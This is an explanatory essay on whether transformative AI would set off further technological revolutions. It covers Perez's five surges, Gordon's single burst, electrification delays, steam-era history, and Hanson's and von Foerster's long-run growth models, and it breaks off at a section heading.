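# Technological revolutions after transformative AI: whether one leads to the next, whether they end, and whether the order can be forecast

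## What a technological revolution is, and three views of what follows AI

A technological revolution is a period in which a group of new technologies spreads through an economy and changes how people produce, travel, trade and fight. The usual example is the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Many economists, philosophers and AI researchers now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a change that large, and what would follow it. Some expect further revolutions in science, manufacturing, energy and perhaps the settlement of space. Others expect AI to be the last revolution. Still others regard AI as a late product of the computer revolution, which would mean that the next revolution has to come from another technology.

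Part of the disagreement is about words. *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022) compares how scholars divide up the industrial era. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee see two "machine ages", the second starting around 2000. The economist Robert Gordon counts three industrial revolutions. Klaus Schwab, who popularised the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" while leading the World Economic Forum, counts four, and Carlota Perez counts five. Perez and Murray Leach do not think anyone can prove one of these schemes right, since each was designed to answer a different question.

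### Three sizes of revolution

The smallest thing people call a revolution is a single important invention, such as the atomic bomb. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, use nuclear weapons as their model of deep but narrow change. The bomb irreversibly changed war and diplomacy but left most of the economy much as it was. Their paper defines a change as practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it.

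A general-purpose technology is broader. Most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard cases. *AI and the Economy* (2026) holds that AI already meets all three conditions. The first two are easy to grant, but the third is still largely a forecast. The third also matters most for what comes next, because a technology that prompts other inventions by definition starts some sort of sequence. Electricity led to the light bulb and the telephone, but it is harder to say whether it led to anything as large as itself.

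Perez's five revolutions are at about this level, though each is a bundle of technologies rather than a single one. She looks for several groups of related inventions that arrive together, along with new infrastructure and an input that is cheap and getting cheaper. She dates the beginnings of the five revolutions to 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971.

The largest kind of revolution is a change of growth mode, which changes the pace of everything else. "Growth mode" is the economist Robin Hanson's term for a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate, such as the farming era or the industrial era. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put only farming and industry in this class, and they find no good evidence that any single technology caused either change by itself. Clusters of technologies, together with social conditions, seem to have caused them. Smaller revolutions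 occur within larger ones, so the industrial era contains several general-purpose technologies, each of which contains many inventions.

What comes after AI depends on how large a change one has in mind. Important inventions appear all the time, so another will follow AI, and it may have nothing to do with AI. General-purpose technologies arrive less often, but still within a human lifetime of each other. The starting dates of Perez's revolutions are 33 to 63 years apart, so a successor to computing in the next few decades would not be unusual. Growth modes have changed twice in roughly ten thousand years. A third change would be extraordinary, and anyone who predicts a fourth soon afterwards can't appeal to the typical interval, because two cases are too few to establish one.

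### Transformative AI and the arithmetic of growth

The term "transformative AI" refers to a revolution of the largest size. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that sets off a change at least as significant as the arrival of farming or industry. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation Karnofsky was writing for (now called Coefficient Giving), later found that most people misread this definition, partly because talk of AI as a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar. Schwab's fourth revolution comes after computing in a list of industrial revolutions, whereas Karnofsky's transition would be comparable to the whole industrial era. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone instead reserve "transformative" for changes the size of electricity and call Karnofsky's kind "radically transformative".

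Karnofsky also gave a more detailed version, under which any one of three things would be enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, where that other technology then drives the transition.
- AI that could do the work making up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

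On the research route, AI qualifies as transformative because of what comes after it, so a person who asks what follows transformative AI may be asking about what made it transformative.

A test based on growth rates is easier to apply. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses Ajeya Cotra's threshold, under which AI counts as transformative if it drives gross world product (GWP) to grow by about 20 to 30% a year. GWP is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, and it currently grows by about 3% a year.

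Because growth compounds, the difference between growing at 3% and at 30% a year becomes very large within a few decades. A world economy of 100 units growing at 3% reaches 100 × 1.03²⁵, or about 209, after 25 years. At 30% it reaches 100 × 1.3²⁵, or about 70,600, which is some 700 times its starting size, or nearly three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). An economy growing at 30% expands as much in less than three years as it would in 25 years at 3%. For a yearly growth rate g, written as a fraction, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which gives about 23 years at 3%, just under four years at 20%, and a little over two and a half years at 30%.

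World output has never grown at anything close to 30% a year. Davidson treats this as a serious objection but still concludes that growth above 30% by 2100 is plausible, though far from certain. He also finds stagnation plausible. A change could also meet Karnofsky's definition without meeting the growth test. If a government used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, that might well be a change as significant as the Industrial Revolution, even if world output kept growing at 3% a year.

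### Three views of what follows

The idea that AI is the last revolution goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person would be the last invention people need to make. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar view as common today among those who expect AI far smarter than humans. On this view, either people fail to make such AI pursue the goals they intend and permanently lose power, or they succeed and the AI solves all the other problems. The paper opposes this view, and people who hold it might put it less starkly.

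Perez holds that AI belongs to the computer revolution that began in the 1970s. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Perez and Murray Leach listed AI beside robotics and the internet of things as one part of the information age. The boom that followed does not seem to have changed her view. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) reports that she sees AI as an extension of the computer revolution and expects a financial crash before any golden age.

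*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defends the chain view. On this view, AI that can replace human researchers would first improve AI (an intelligence explosion), then speed up technology in general, and then produce an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories. The paper's central estimate is that, once AI systems do as much research as people do, a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade is more likely than not, unless the world agrees to slow down.

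We should see different things over the coming decades depending on which view is right, though not all of the differences would show early. If Perez is right, world growth would stay near its present rate. Investors would lose a great deal of money, and AI would then spread through ordinary industries over a long period. How well that went would depend heavily on governments. The next revolution would come from another technology, after the computing revolution had ended.

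On the chain view, mathematics, computer science and the parts of biology that run on simulation should speed up first. Drug development and particle physics should lag because slow or expensive experiments are a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits output however plentiful the other inputs become. Capable robots would come later and get cheaper along an experience curve, the regular fall in a product's unit cost each time its cumulative production doubles. Economic growth should change little until after that, so a few more years of 3% growth would be weak evidence against the chain view. It would be strong evidence against the view if AI did most of the world's research for a decade and other technologies still advanced at their old pace.

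The last-revolution view is hard to test because it predicts much the same burst of progress as the chain view for quite a while before the two diverge. "Last" could mean that the world reaches technological maturity, a state in which it has developed nearly every useful technology that physics allows. Or it could mean lock-in, where a regime or a set of values becomes so hard to change that later inventions no longer alter who is in charge or what they want. Someone who expects a chain thinks that decisions made between one revolution and the next, such as those about weapons or the ownership of resources in space, will still matter a great deal.

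Supporters of every view would claim a middling result as evidence for their own. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models two scenarios. In one, AI raises growth slightly, about as much as earlier information technology did. In the other, it brings a new industrial revolution. To estimate the larger effect, the paper compares growth in world output per person before and after earlier revolutions. The rate rose from 0.54% to 1.20% a year around the revolution of 1870 to 1914, and from 1.20% to 2.50% around the digital one. Another doubling would bring it to about 5%, which would be astonishing by ordinary standards but still far below Cotra's threshold.

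The historical comparison is also somewhat doubtful. Davidson points out that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at about 2% a year for some 150 years, with no apparent acceleration when computers arrived. A rise in the world average after 1970 may be due more to poorer countries catching up than to digital technology.

### Whether, in what order, and when

People who discuss the sequence of revolutions tend to treat three questions as one: whether one revolution leads to the next, what order the changes would come in, and when they would happen.

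One revolution leads to another only if it helps cause it, so showing that one followed the other isn't enough. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that the domestication of plants and the steam engine each seem to have started a much larger transformation, while nuclear weapons did not, at least not directly. They say the reasons for this difference are underexplored. Someone who gives each of three links in a chain of revolutions a 70% chance of holding, provided that the one before it held, should give the whole chain only about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so people who find each step convincing can easily become far too confident in the final outcome.

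The order of these changes depends mostly on what each one requires. Factories that build factories without human labour can't arrive before machines that can do the manual work. Other changes have no fixed order. A big expansion of energy supply, for example, could come before the robots or because of them. There may also be feedback loops, in which a process's output is one of its own inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts faster research before faster industry, but it also predicts that robots will eventually run the experiments that limit the pace of research. In that case, part of the industrial change would speed up the scientific one, and neither would clearly come first.

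Someone can be fairly sure that one revolution will lead to the next, and in what order, while having very little idea of when, because dates also depend on the rate of progress. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the arrival of transformative AI looked like the kind of development that is nearly impossible to forecast, but he still put the chance of it by 2036 at 10% or more.

A forecaster can also produce a date without explaining causes by taking an outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out rather than from the details of the case at hand. David Roodman, another colleague of Davidson, fitted a simple curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Growth over that span was superexponential, meaning the percentage growth rate rose as the economy got larger. Carried forward, the curve goes to infinity by 2047. Output can't become infinite, so the curve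 has to fail before then, and it doesn't show which technology would be responsible for the growth up to that point.

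## How earlier revolutions led to the next

To find out whether one revolution helps cause another, a historian has to trace particular inventions and ask why people made them when they did. The best-known example is the path from flooded coal mines in England to the railways, which took a little over a century.

### From flooded mines to railways

By 1700 English miners had dug out much of the coal near the surface, and deeper pits filled with water. Mine owners drained them with horses or waterwheels, at a cost that rose with depth. A cheaper way to lift water would give them access to coal they already knew was there. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built a steam pump at a colliery near Dudley. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The engine turned no more than about 1% of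 the energy in its coal into useful work. Fuel would have made it ruinously expensive to run in most places, but at a coal mine it could burn small coal that the owner had trouble selling.

The pump made deep coal cheaper to mine. British coal output grew from roughly 3 million tons in 1700 to about 15 million in 1800, though canals and a growing population also contributed a lot. The cost of fuel now limited where people could use the engine. Cornish tin and copper mines also flooded, but their owners had to ship coal from Wales, so they had a strong reason to want an engine that burned less.

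Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder that a jet of cold water had just chilled. In 1769 James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, patented a separate chamber for condensing the steam, so that the cylinder could stay hot. His engines did the same pumping with about a third of the coal. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged customers a third of what they saved on fuel, which made the engine most attractive where coal was expensive.

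The next obstacles were the supply of iron and the skill to shape it. No workshop could bore a cylinder accurately enough for Watt's design until 1774, when the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a new boring machine, intended for cannon. Iron was scarce because smelters burned charcoal, and woodland could supply only a limited amount each year. Abraham Darby had smelted iron with coke (coal baked to drive off its impurities) as early as 1709, but few ironmasters copied him for about forty years. One difficulty was that coke furnaces need a strong, steady blast of air, and the waterwheels that drove the bellows slowed down in dry weather. Steam engines removed that limit, at first by pumping water back up to the wheel. In 1776 Wilkinson used one of Watt's first engines to blow a furnace directly. British pig iron output rose from about 70,000 tons in 1788 to about 250,000 in 1806.

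By then coal and iron were cheap at the pit or the furnace and expensive a few miles away, because carting coal about ten miles could double its price. Colliery owners, who already used horses to pull wagons along rails, stood to gain most from better transport. Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive at a Welsh ironworks in 1804, but its weight broke the brittle cast-iron rails. Stronger rolled-iron rails arrived around 1820. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, mainly to carry coal, and in 1829 the *Rocket* won the trial to choose a locomotive for the Liverpool and Manchester line. By 1850 Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway, and the railways had become large buyers of the coal and iron that had made them possible.

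The actual sequence was less tidy. Darby's coke furnace came before Newcomen's pump, and for decades neither depended much on the other. A flooded mine with a steam pump was also not enough to start the sequence. Mine owners near Liège and in what is now Slovakia bought Newcomen engines in the 1720s, but the next big improvement was made elsewhere.

Steam also did little for the economy as a whole for more than a century. Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford, whose opening in 1771 is Perez's starting date for the Industrial Revolution, was powered by water. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, nearly 120 years after Newcomen's pump, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy.

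### Four kinds of link

A new technology can help cause another by making an input cheaper. Cheap coal made it worth running engines and furnaces that would have lost money if coal had been more expensive. Once steel became cheap in the 1870s, companies could build steamships, long bridges and transcontinental railways that had been too expensive or too weak when made of iron. In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, Perez (2009) also requires the cheap input behind each revolution to be useful almost everywhere and plentiful enough that nobody expects it to run out.

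An invention can also move a bottleneck. Once mines could be drained, fuel economy became the problem, and once engines and furnaces improved, transport eventually did. In the cotton industry, John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. James Hargreaves and Arkwright responded with spinning machines in the 1760s, and yarn became so plentiful that weaving held production back until mechanical looms replaced the hand weavers. Kishtainy describes hand-loom weavers in mid-nineteenth-century Manchester working 18 hours a day for collapsing wages. A new bottleneck gives people a reason to look for a solution, but they still have to find one, and the mechanical loom took decades to work well.

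New instruments for research are a third kind of link, and electricity provides a good example. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while passing high-voltage current through a glass tube. Other scientists later used X-rays to work out the structure of crystals, and in 1953 X-ray photographs helped reveal the structure of DNA, which nobody in 1895 could have predicted. Steam is a poorer example. Thermodynamics grew out of the French engineer Sadi Carnot's 1824 work on the theoretical limit of what any heat engine could do, but Carnot was studying the engine, not using it to study something else.

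Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a new method of invention, which would make it a link of this kind. The view that AI will start a chain of further revolutions depends heavily on AI being such a method, so the history of coal and steam supports that view less than people might expect.

Finally, a technology can bring new forms of organisation. Railways were so large and complicated that their managers had to invent ways of running them. Perez adds that the railways, the telegraph and cheap post turned British banking from isolated local firms into national networks of branches. Later, many other industries copied Ford's assembly line. These changes are easy to overlook because nobody can patent or exhibit them, but the time it takes to develop them accounts for much of the delay between an invention and its benefits.

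### General-purpose technologies and the long delay

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed a theory of this sort of history in 1995. They argued that a general-purpose technology opens up opportunities but leaves its users to do much of the inventing. In their model, z is the quality of the general technology, such as the electric motor, T is the quality of one industry's own methods, and π is what that industry earns. The central assumption is ∂²π/∂z∂T > 0, which means that a better motor raises the payoff from improving the factory, and vice versa. Motor makers and factory owners would each gain if the other invested more, but neither collects the full benefit of its own work, so both tend to invest too little and too late.

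The theory explains how a single invention could affect a whole economy, but it is hard to say which inventions it covers. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, discuss a list by other economists that runs from the waterwheel to lasers and includes the factory system. They worry that history has not been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Some entries may be parts of a larger revolution, and some episodes may be several technologies coming together. This matters a good deal for anyone who counts past revolutions to predict the next.

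Paul David's favourite case was the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories first used it to drive machinery in about 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Yet in 1899, according to David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. He remarked that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Electric motors' share of factory power passed 50% around the end of the First World War and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

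For much of that time, factory owners used electricity to do what steam had done. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran down from it to rows of machines. The shaft and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. Devine mentions a Connecticut textile mill where a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could not remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work until each machine had its own motor.

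David and Wright give two main reasons for the delay. Power from the electricity companies became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because state regulation replaced town regulation and let the companies build larger networks. It also rarely paid to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked. When firms built new plants in the 1920s, the gains were large. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Figures in Devine show that output per hour of work rose by 28% over the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten.

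Electricity was only one cause of the 1920s boom. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, Congress then restricted it by law, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier, after adjusting for inflation. Employers hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. David and Wright attribute the boom to two largely separate developments coming together, so it is risky to infer a standard forty-year delay from this one case.

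Other economists have tried to explain why the early years can look so bad. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, from *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new general-purpose technology sets off investment in the other inputs it needs. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall until enough of those inputs exist. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson add a measurement problem in their "productivity J-curve". According to Wladawsky-Berger (2019), they think such technologies require large investments that statisticians often fail to record, such as in new ways of organising production.

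Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes goods worth 100 a year, then takes ten workers off production for a year to redesign the business around a new machine. That year it makes goods worth 90 with the same payroll, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, even if the redesign is worth more than the missing goods. Some years later the redesign increases the firm's output, and productivity seems to leap because nobody recorded the redesign as an asset. On a graph, the dip and later rise look roughly like the letter J.

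Kishtainy wrote in December 2025 that AI had so far added only modestly to productivity. He also expects its effects to arrive faster than those of steam or electricity, since computers took less time to raise productivity than early steam did. The J-curve and the history of electrification both make a slow start less worrying for people who expect a lot from AI. But a technology that never has large effects would also start slowly, so no one can tell from weak early figures which kind of technology AI is.

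### Perez's five surges

Carlota Perez goes further than the theory of general-purpose technologies, because she thinks revolutions follow one another in a regular pattern. She calls the spread of each one a "great surge of development". The table gives the events and inputs she uses to define each revolution.

| Surge | Starting event | Cheap input | New infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771, Arkwright's mill opens | Water power | Canals, turnpike roads |
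| Steam and railways | 1829, trial of the *Rocket* | Coal | Railways, telegraph, national post |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875, Carnegie's steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | Steel | Steamship routes, transcontinental railways |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908, first Model T Ford | Oil | Roads, electricity in homes |
| Information and telecommunications | 1971, Intel's microprocessor | Microprocessors | Digital networks, the internet |

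Each surge has two main periods, installation and deployment. During installation, investors pour money into the new technologies while old industries and skills lose value and inequality rises. The period ends in a financial bubble and a crash, as in the railway mania of the 1840s and the boom of the 1920s. A difficult turning point follows. If governments then regulate finance and steer investment, deployment brings a golden age in which many more people benefit, as in the decades after 1945.

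In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), Perez explains why a new revolution then begins. The industries of a revolution tend to mature at about the same time. They run out of ways to raise productivity or find new customers, profits come under pressure, and firms search harder for something radically new. She believes this happened in the 1970s, when mass production was exhausted and microelectronics took over. With coal and steam, by contrast, the success of one invention made the next worth attempting. Both mechanisms could be real, but they lead to different expectations. If Perez is right, a new revolution should be least likely while the current one still has plenty of profitable uses left.

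This is largely why she places AI inside the fifth surge. She told Lebdioui that a set of technologies counts as a revolution only if it raises productivity across the economy, draws on skills that reinforce one another, and provides a new infrastructure that widens markets. She says green technologies fail the second test because being an expert in solar power doesn't make someone an expert in wind. AI passes it, but as a member of the existing family of technologies, since expertise in chips, software, the internet or AI helps with the others. Most people also use AI over the internet, which is the infrastructure of the fifth surge.

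Kishtainy disagrees with Perez and counts AI as a separate general-purpose technology, comparable to steam, electricity and computing. Perez's case is stronger on where AI came from than on what it might do. Earlier revolutions also borrowed from older ones. The railways of her second surge used the steam engine, which was already more than a century old, and the fourth surge extended the electricity networks of the third.

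A more basic objection to Perez's scheme is that she picked the dates after the fact. Andrew Tylecote, an economist who worked from much the same history, started his revolutions in 1780, 1850, 1896 and 1945, because he looked for upturns in the economy where Perez looks for the first appearance of new technologies. The surge that began in 1875 is named after electricity, yet most American factories electrified after 1908, during the next surge. Perez also says that both the installation period and the turning point of the present surge have lasted longer than any before them, but she doesn't treat this as evidence against the pattern. If the gap between the fifth and sixth surges falls anywhere in the historical range of 33 to 63 years, the sixth begins between 2004 and 2034, which is too wide a range to be a useful forecast.

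Perez recognised the fifth surge as it was happening. While studying the oil price shock in Venezuela in the mid-1970s, she concluded that cheap microelectronics would replace cheap oil as the driver of innovation, and she published the theory in 1983. This was a fairly impressive success, but a single success is little evidence of how reliable the method is.

Statistics haven't resolved the question either. In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev described waves of about fifty years in prices and production, and Joseph Schumpeter later attributed them to bursts of innovation. Simon Kuznets, reviewing Schumpeter's book in 1940, doubted that the evidence showed any such cycle. Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel reported in 2010 finding waves of 52 or 53 years in world output from 1870 to 2007. But those 137 years could hold fewer than three such waves, and they include two world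 wars and the Great Depression. Perez avoids the dispute by dropping the claim that her surges must appear as regular upswings and downswings in output, which makes her theory more plausible as history but harder to test.

### Gordon's single burst

Robert Gordon draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same inventions, arguing that those of 1870 to 1970 were a single burst, larger than anything before or since, and that nothing like it can happen again. Electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, piped water and sewers, the telephone, and modern chemicals and medicines changed almost every part of ordinary life within about three generations. Perez places two surges in that period, the third and fourth of a continuing series.

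His main reason is that many of these gains, such as bringing running water into a house, can occur only once. About a quarter of Americans lived in towns and cities in 1870 and nearly three-quarters did in 1970, and no country can repeat a change of that size. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958, and passengers today fly no faster. Gordon's figures for American productivity fit this account. After allowing for growth in labour and capital, productivity rose after 1970 at only about a third of the rate of the previous fifty years. Computers raised the rate for roughly a decade from the mid-1990s, and then it fell back.

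One reply, based on the history of electrification, is that the gains from computing were still coming. David and Wright made roughly this case in 1999, when they saw early signs that productivity growth would speed up. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that the productivity slowdown was worse in the computer era than in the electrical one, but they took the continuing fall in computer prices as grounds for optimism. The slowdown that followed fits Gordon's view better than theirs. Anyone who still attributes slow productivity growth to a delay has to explain why the delay has lasted more than fifty years since the microprocessor.

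A better reply is that Gordon's argument rules out a repeat of particular inventions but is little evidence against different ones. For example, a writer in 1870 could have correctly said that Britain would get its railways only once. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern University, argues that better scientific instruments keep making new fields possible to explore, so a list of past inventions is a poor guide to what remains. Gordon can fairly answer that computers and gene sequencers have been available for decades without bringing back the growth of the 1950s. But his figures come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so they can't show what would happen if machines took over most of it.

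## Economic growth as a series of jumps or one accelerating curve

Gordon and Mokyr argue about particular inventions, while other economists look for a pattern in the size of the world economy over thousands of years. These economists mostly agree that growth has sped up, but they disagree about how. Robin Hanson sees a few long periods of steady growth with sudden jumps between them. David Roodman, like several researchers before him, fits a single, steadily steepening curve, from which the farming and industrial revolutions are only small deviations. Extending either pattern forward gives a startling forecast for this century.

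### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) starts from estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. Direct figures exist only for the last century or two, so De Long estimated earlier output from population, which is a rough guide because people lived close to subsistence for most of history. Hanson later replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer ones from genetic studies, and by the May 2000 revision he had 54 data points covering two million years.

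A quantity that grows steadily doubles in a fixed time D, so its size at time t is c·2^(t/D), where c sets the starting size. Hanson's first model adds up several such terms:

W(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Each term represents one way of making a living. A fast-growing term can start out too small to notice and then overtake everything else within a few doublings. Suppose 99% of an economy grows by 3% a year and the other 1% doubles every year. The whole economy grows by about 4% in the first year, which looks ordinary. After three years it is growing by nearly 10% a year, and after seven by more than 50%, although neither part's growth rate has changed.

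Hanson's second model combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), a formula economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES). When a = 1, the formula adds the two modes. A higher value makes the change from one mode to the next more sudden, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson's fit gave 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. These values are fairly plausible, since hunters and farmers competed for the same land, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming in return.

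| Growth mode | Doubling time, sum of four terms | Doubling time, CES with three terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years, dominant from about 4700 BCE | 909 years, dominant from about 4900 BCE |
| No clear name | 58 years, dominant from 1730 | (not needed) |
| Industry | 15 years, dominant from 1903 | 6.3 years, dominant from 2020 |

Hanson based his forecast on the assumption that the next jump would resemble the earlier ones. In the CES version, which he preferred, farming grew about 240 times faster than hunting, and industry about 145 times faster than farming. He also counted an earlier jump. The largest animal brain had doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, and the human population then grew about 150 times faster than that. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these factors gives a next doubling time of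 between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year.

His dates for the jump were much less consistent. If each mode lasts until the economy has grown by about the same factor as in an earlier one, the CES version gives 1976, 1996 or 2072. The first two had already passed when he wrote. A different way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

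Hanson also had to explain why an economy capable of faster growth did not grow faster earlier. He thought the simplest answer was that a new mode cannot work until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He mentioned computers that do most human work as one candidate for the next mode. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil expected this to become possible around the mid-2020s, when a desktop computer would match the raw computing power of a brain.

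### How much two or three jumps can support

Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time narrowed considerably between 1998 and 2000. In June 1998, his summary, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years. By April 2000 he expected a matter of weeks, and the abstract of the December 2000 version gives the time as days. The change from weeks to days may be mostly wording, since two weeks is fourteen days.

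The difference between the forecasts seems to have come mainly from the choice of formula. The 1998 summary has the present economy doubling every 15 years, as the sum-of-exponentials model does, and in May 2000 that model still gave a forecast range of about 0.05 to 4 years. Its average error in fitting the past was 1.8%, against 1.7% for the CES version. The two models therefore fit the historical data almost equally well, though their forecasts can differ by a factor of about 100.

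Much of the difference comes from the 58-year term in the table, which Hanson found hard to interpret. The sum includes it because the Industrial Revolution was too gradual to fit a single jump. The term splits the change to modern growth into two modest accelerations, of about 15 times and 4 times, instead of one enormous one. The forecast therefore depends on whether the Industrial Revolution counts as one revolution or two. Perez, Gordon and Tylecote have the same problem counting the revolutions of the past two centuries.

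The data also changed between drafts. Finney (2000), commenting on the March draft, quoted a hunting-era doubling time of 130,000 years. Two months later, Hanson's figure was 224,000 years. Finney was also alarmed to learn that De Long had included a factor of four for improvements in the quality of goods since 1800, a factor De Long considered somewhat arbitrary.

Even perfect data would leave very few past jumps to forecast from. Suppose that the sizes of the jumps are independent draws from one fixed distribution, roughly as Hanson assumes. The next draw is then as likely as any other to be the largest or the smallest, so the chance that it falls outside the range of the previous n is 2/(n + 1). That chance is two in three with two past jumps and one in two with three. Hanson's range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks uses three past jumps, which requires counting animal brains as an economy, and it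 has only an even chance of containing the right answer if everything else in his method is correct.

Hanson tested his models by refitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted only a 22-fold rise. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was very close to the later estimate, but it put the changeover to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that timing was harder to estimate than growth rates.

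Growth since then has been slower than his preferred version predicted. In that version, the growth rate is a weighted average of the old and new modes' rates, with equal weights in 2020. Farming, the old mode, has a rate close to zero, and doubling every 6.3 years, as in the new mode, means growing about 11% a year. The world economy should therefore have been growing by about 5.5% a year and doubling every 12 or 13 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Allowing for better products, as De Long did, would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

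Hanson's method, if applied repeatedly, also implies that an endless series of growth modes would finish in a finite time. Suppose each mode lasts for n doublings and has a doubling time r times shorter than the previous mode's. If the first new mode doubles in time D, that mode and all later ones together take nD(1 + 1/r + 1/r² + …), which equals nD·r/(r − 1). With nine doublings per mode, a first doubling time of two weeks and r = 150, the whole series would be over in about 18 weeks. Hanson thought it quite unreasonable to expect an endless series. He believed that growth would reach physical limits at most a few decades after the next jump. Even a mode that doubled only every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, more than any before it, would finish in forty years.

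### A curve that reaches infinity

The rival model has no separate modes. It makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy (or of the population), y:

growth rate = s·y^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant. If B is 1, it doubles whenever y doubles. Any B above 0 makes growth superexponential.

The growth rate is the yearly change in y divided by y, so dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Starting from a size y₀ and solving for later times gives

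y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

As t increases, the right-hand side falls steadily. When it reaches zero, y is infinite, and this happens at t = 1/(B·s·y₀^B). But s·y₀^B is just the growth rate at the start, so the time left is

1/(B × current growth rate)

A steady exponential eventually passes any given number, but it is finite at every date. On the superexponential curve, each doubling of the growth rate halves the time left before the curve reaches infinity, so infinitely many doublings fit into a limited number of years.

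Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this kind of curve to world population in 1960. They used 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years and found a B of about 1. In their *Science* article, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) quotes their warning that "our great-great-grandchildren will not starve. They will be squeezed to death." Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) describes the paper as a warning about where the trend would lead if nobody changed it. They did not mean the prediction literally, and Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026) points out that the date was von Foerster's birthday.

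The date has now passed, and the curve proved far too high, though not at first. With B = 1, population is a constant divided by the years remaining, so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. A curve of this kind that starts at 3 billion in November 1960, with 66 years to go, reaches 5 billion in 1987, as the world did. It then reaches 6 billion in late 1993, about five years too early, and 12 billion in 2010, when the true figure was about 7 billion. A year before the end, it reaches 198 billion. TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026* puts the actual population at about 8.3 billion, roughly 4% of that.

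A curve can pass this kind of test even after growth has stopped following it. In the 1970s and 1980s the population forecast came closer than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK, yet the growth rate of the world's population had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that population had grown because more children survived, and that as fewer children died, families chose to have fewer. The United Nations now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

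### More people, more ideas

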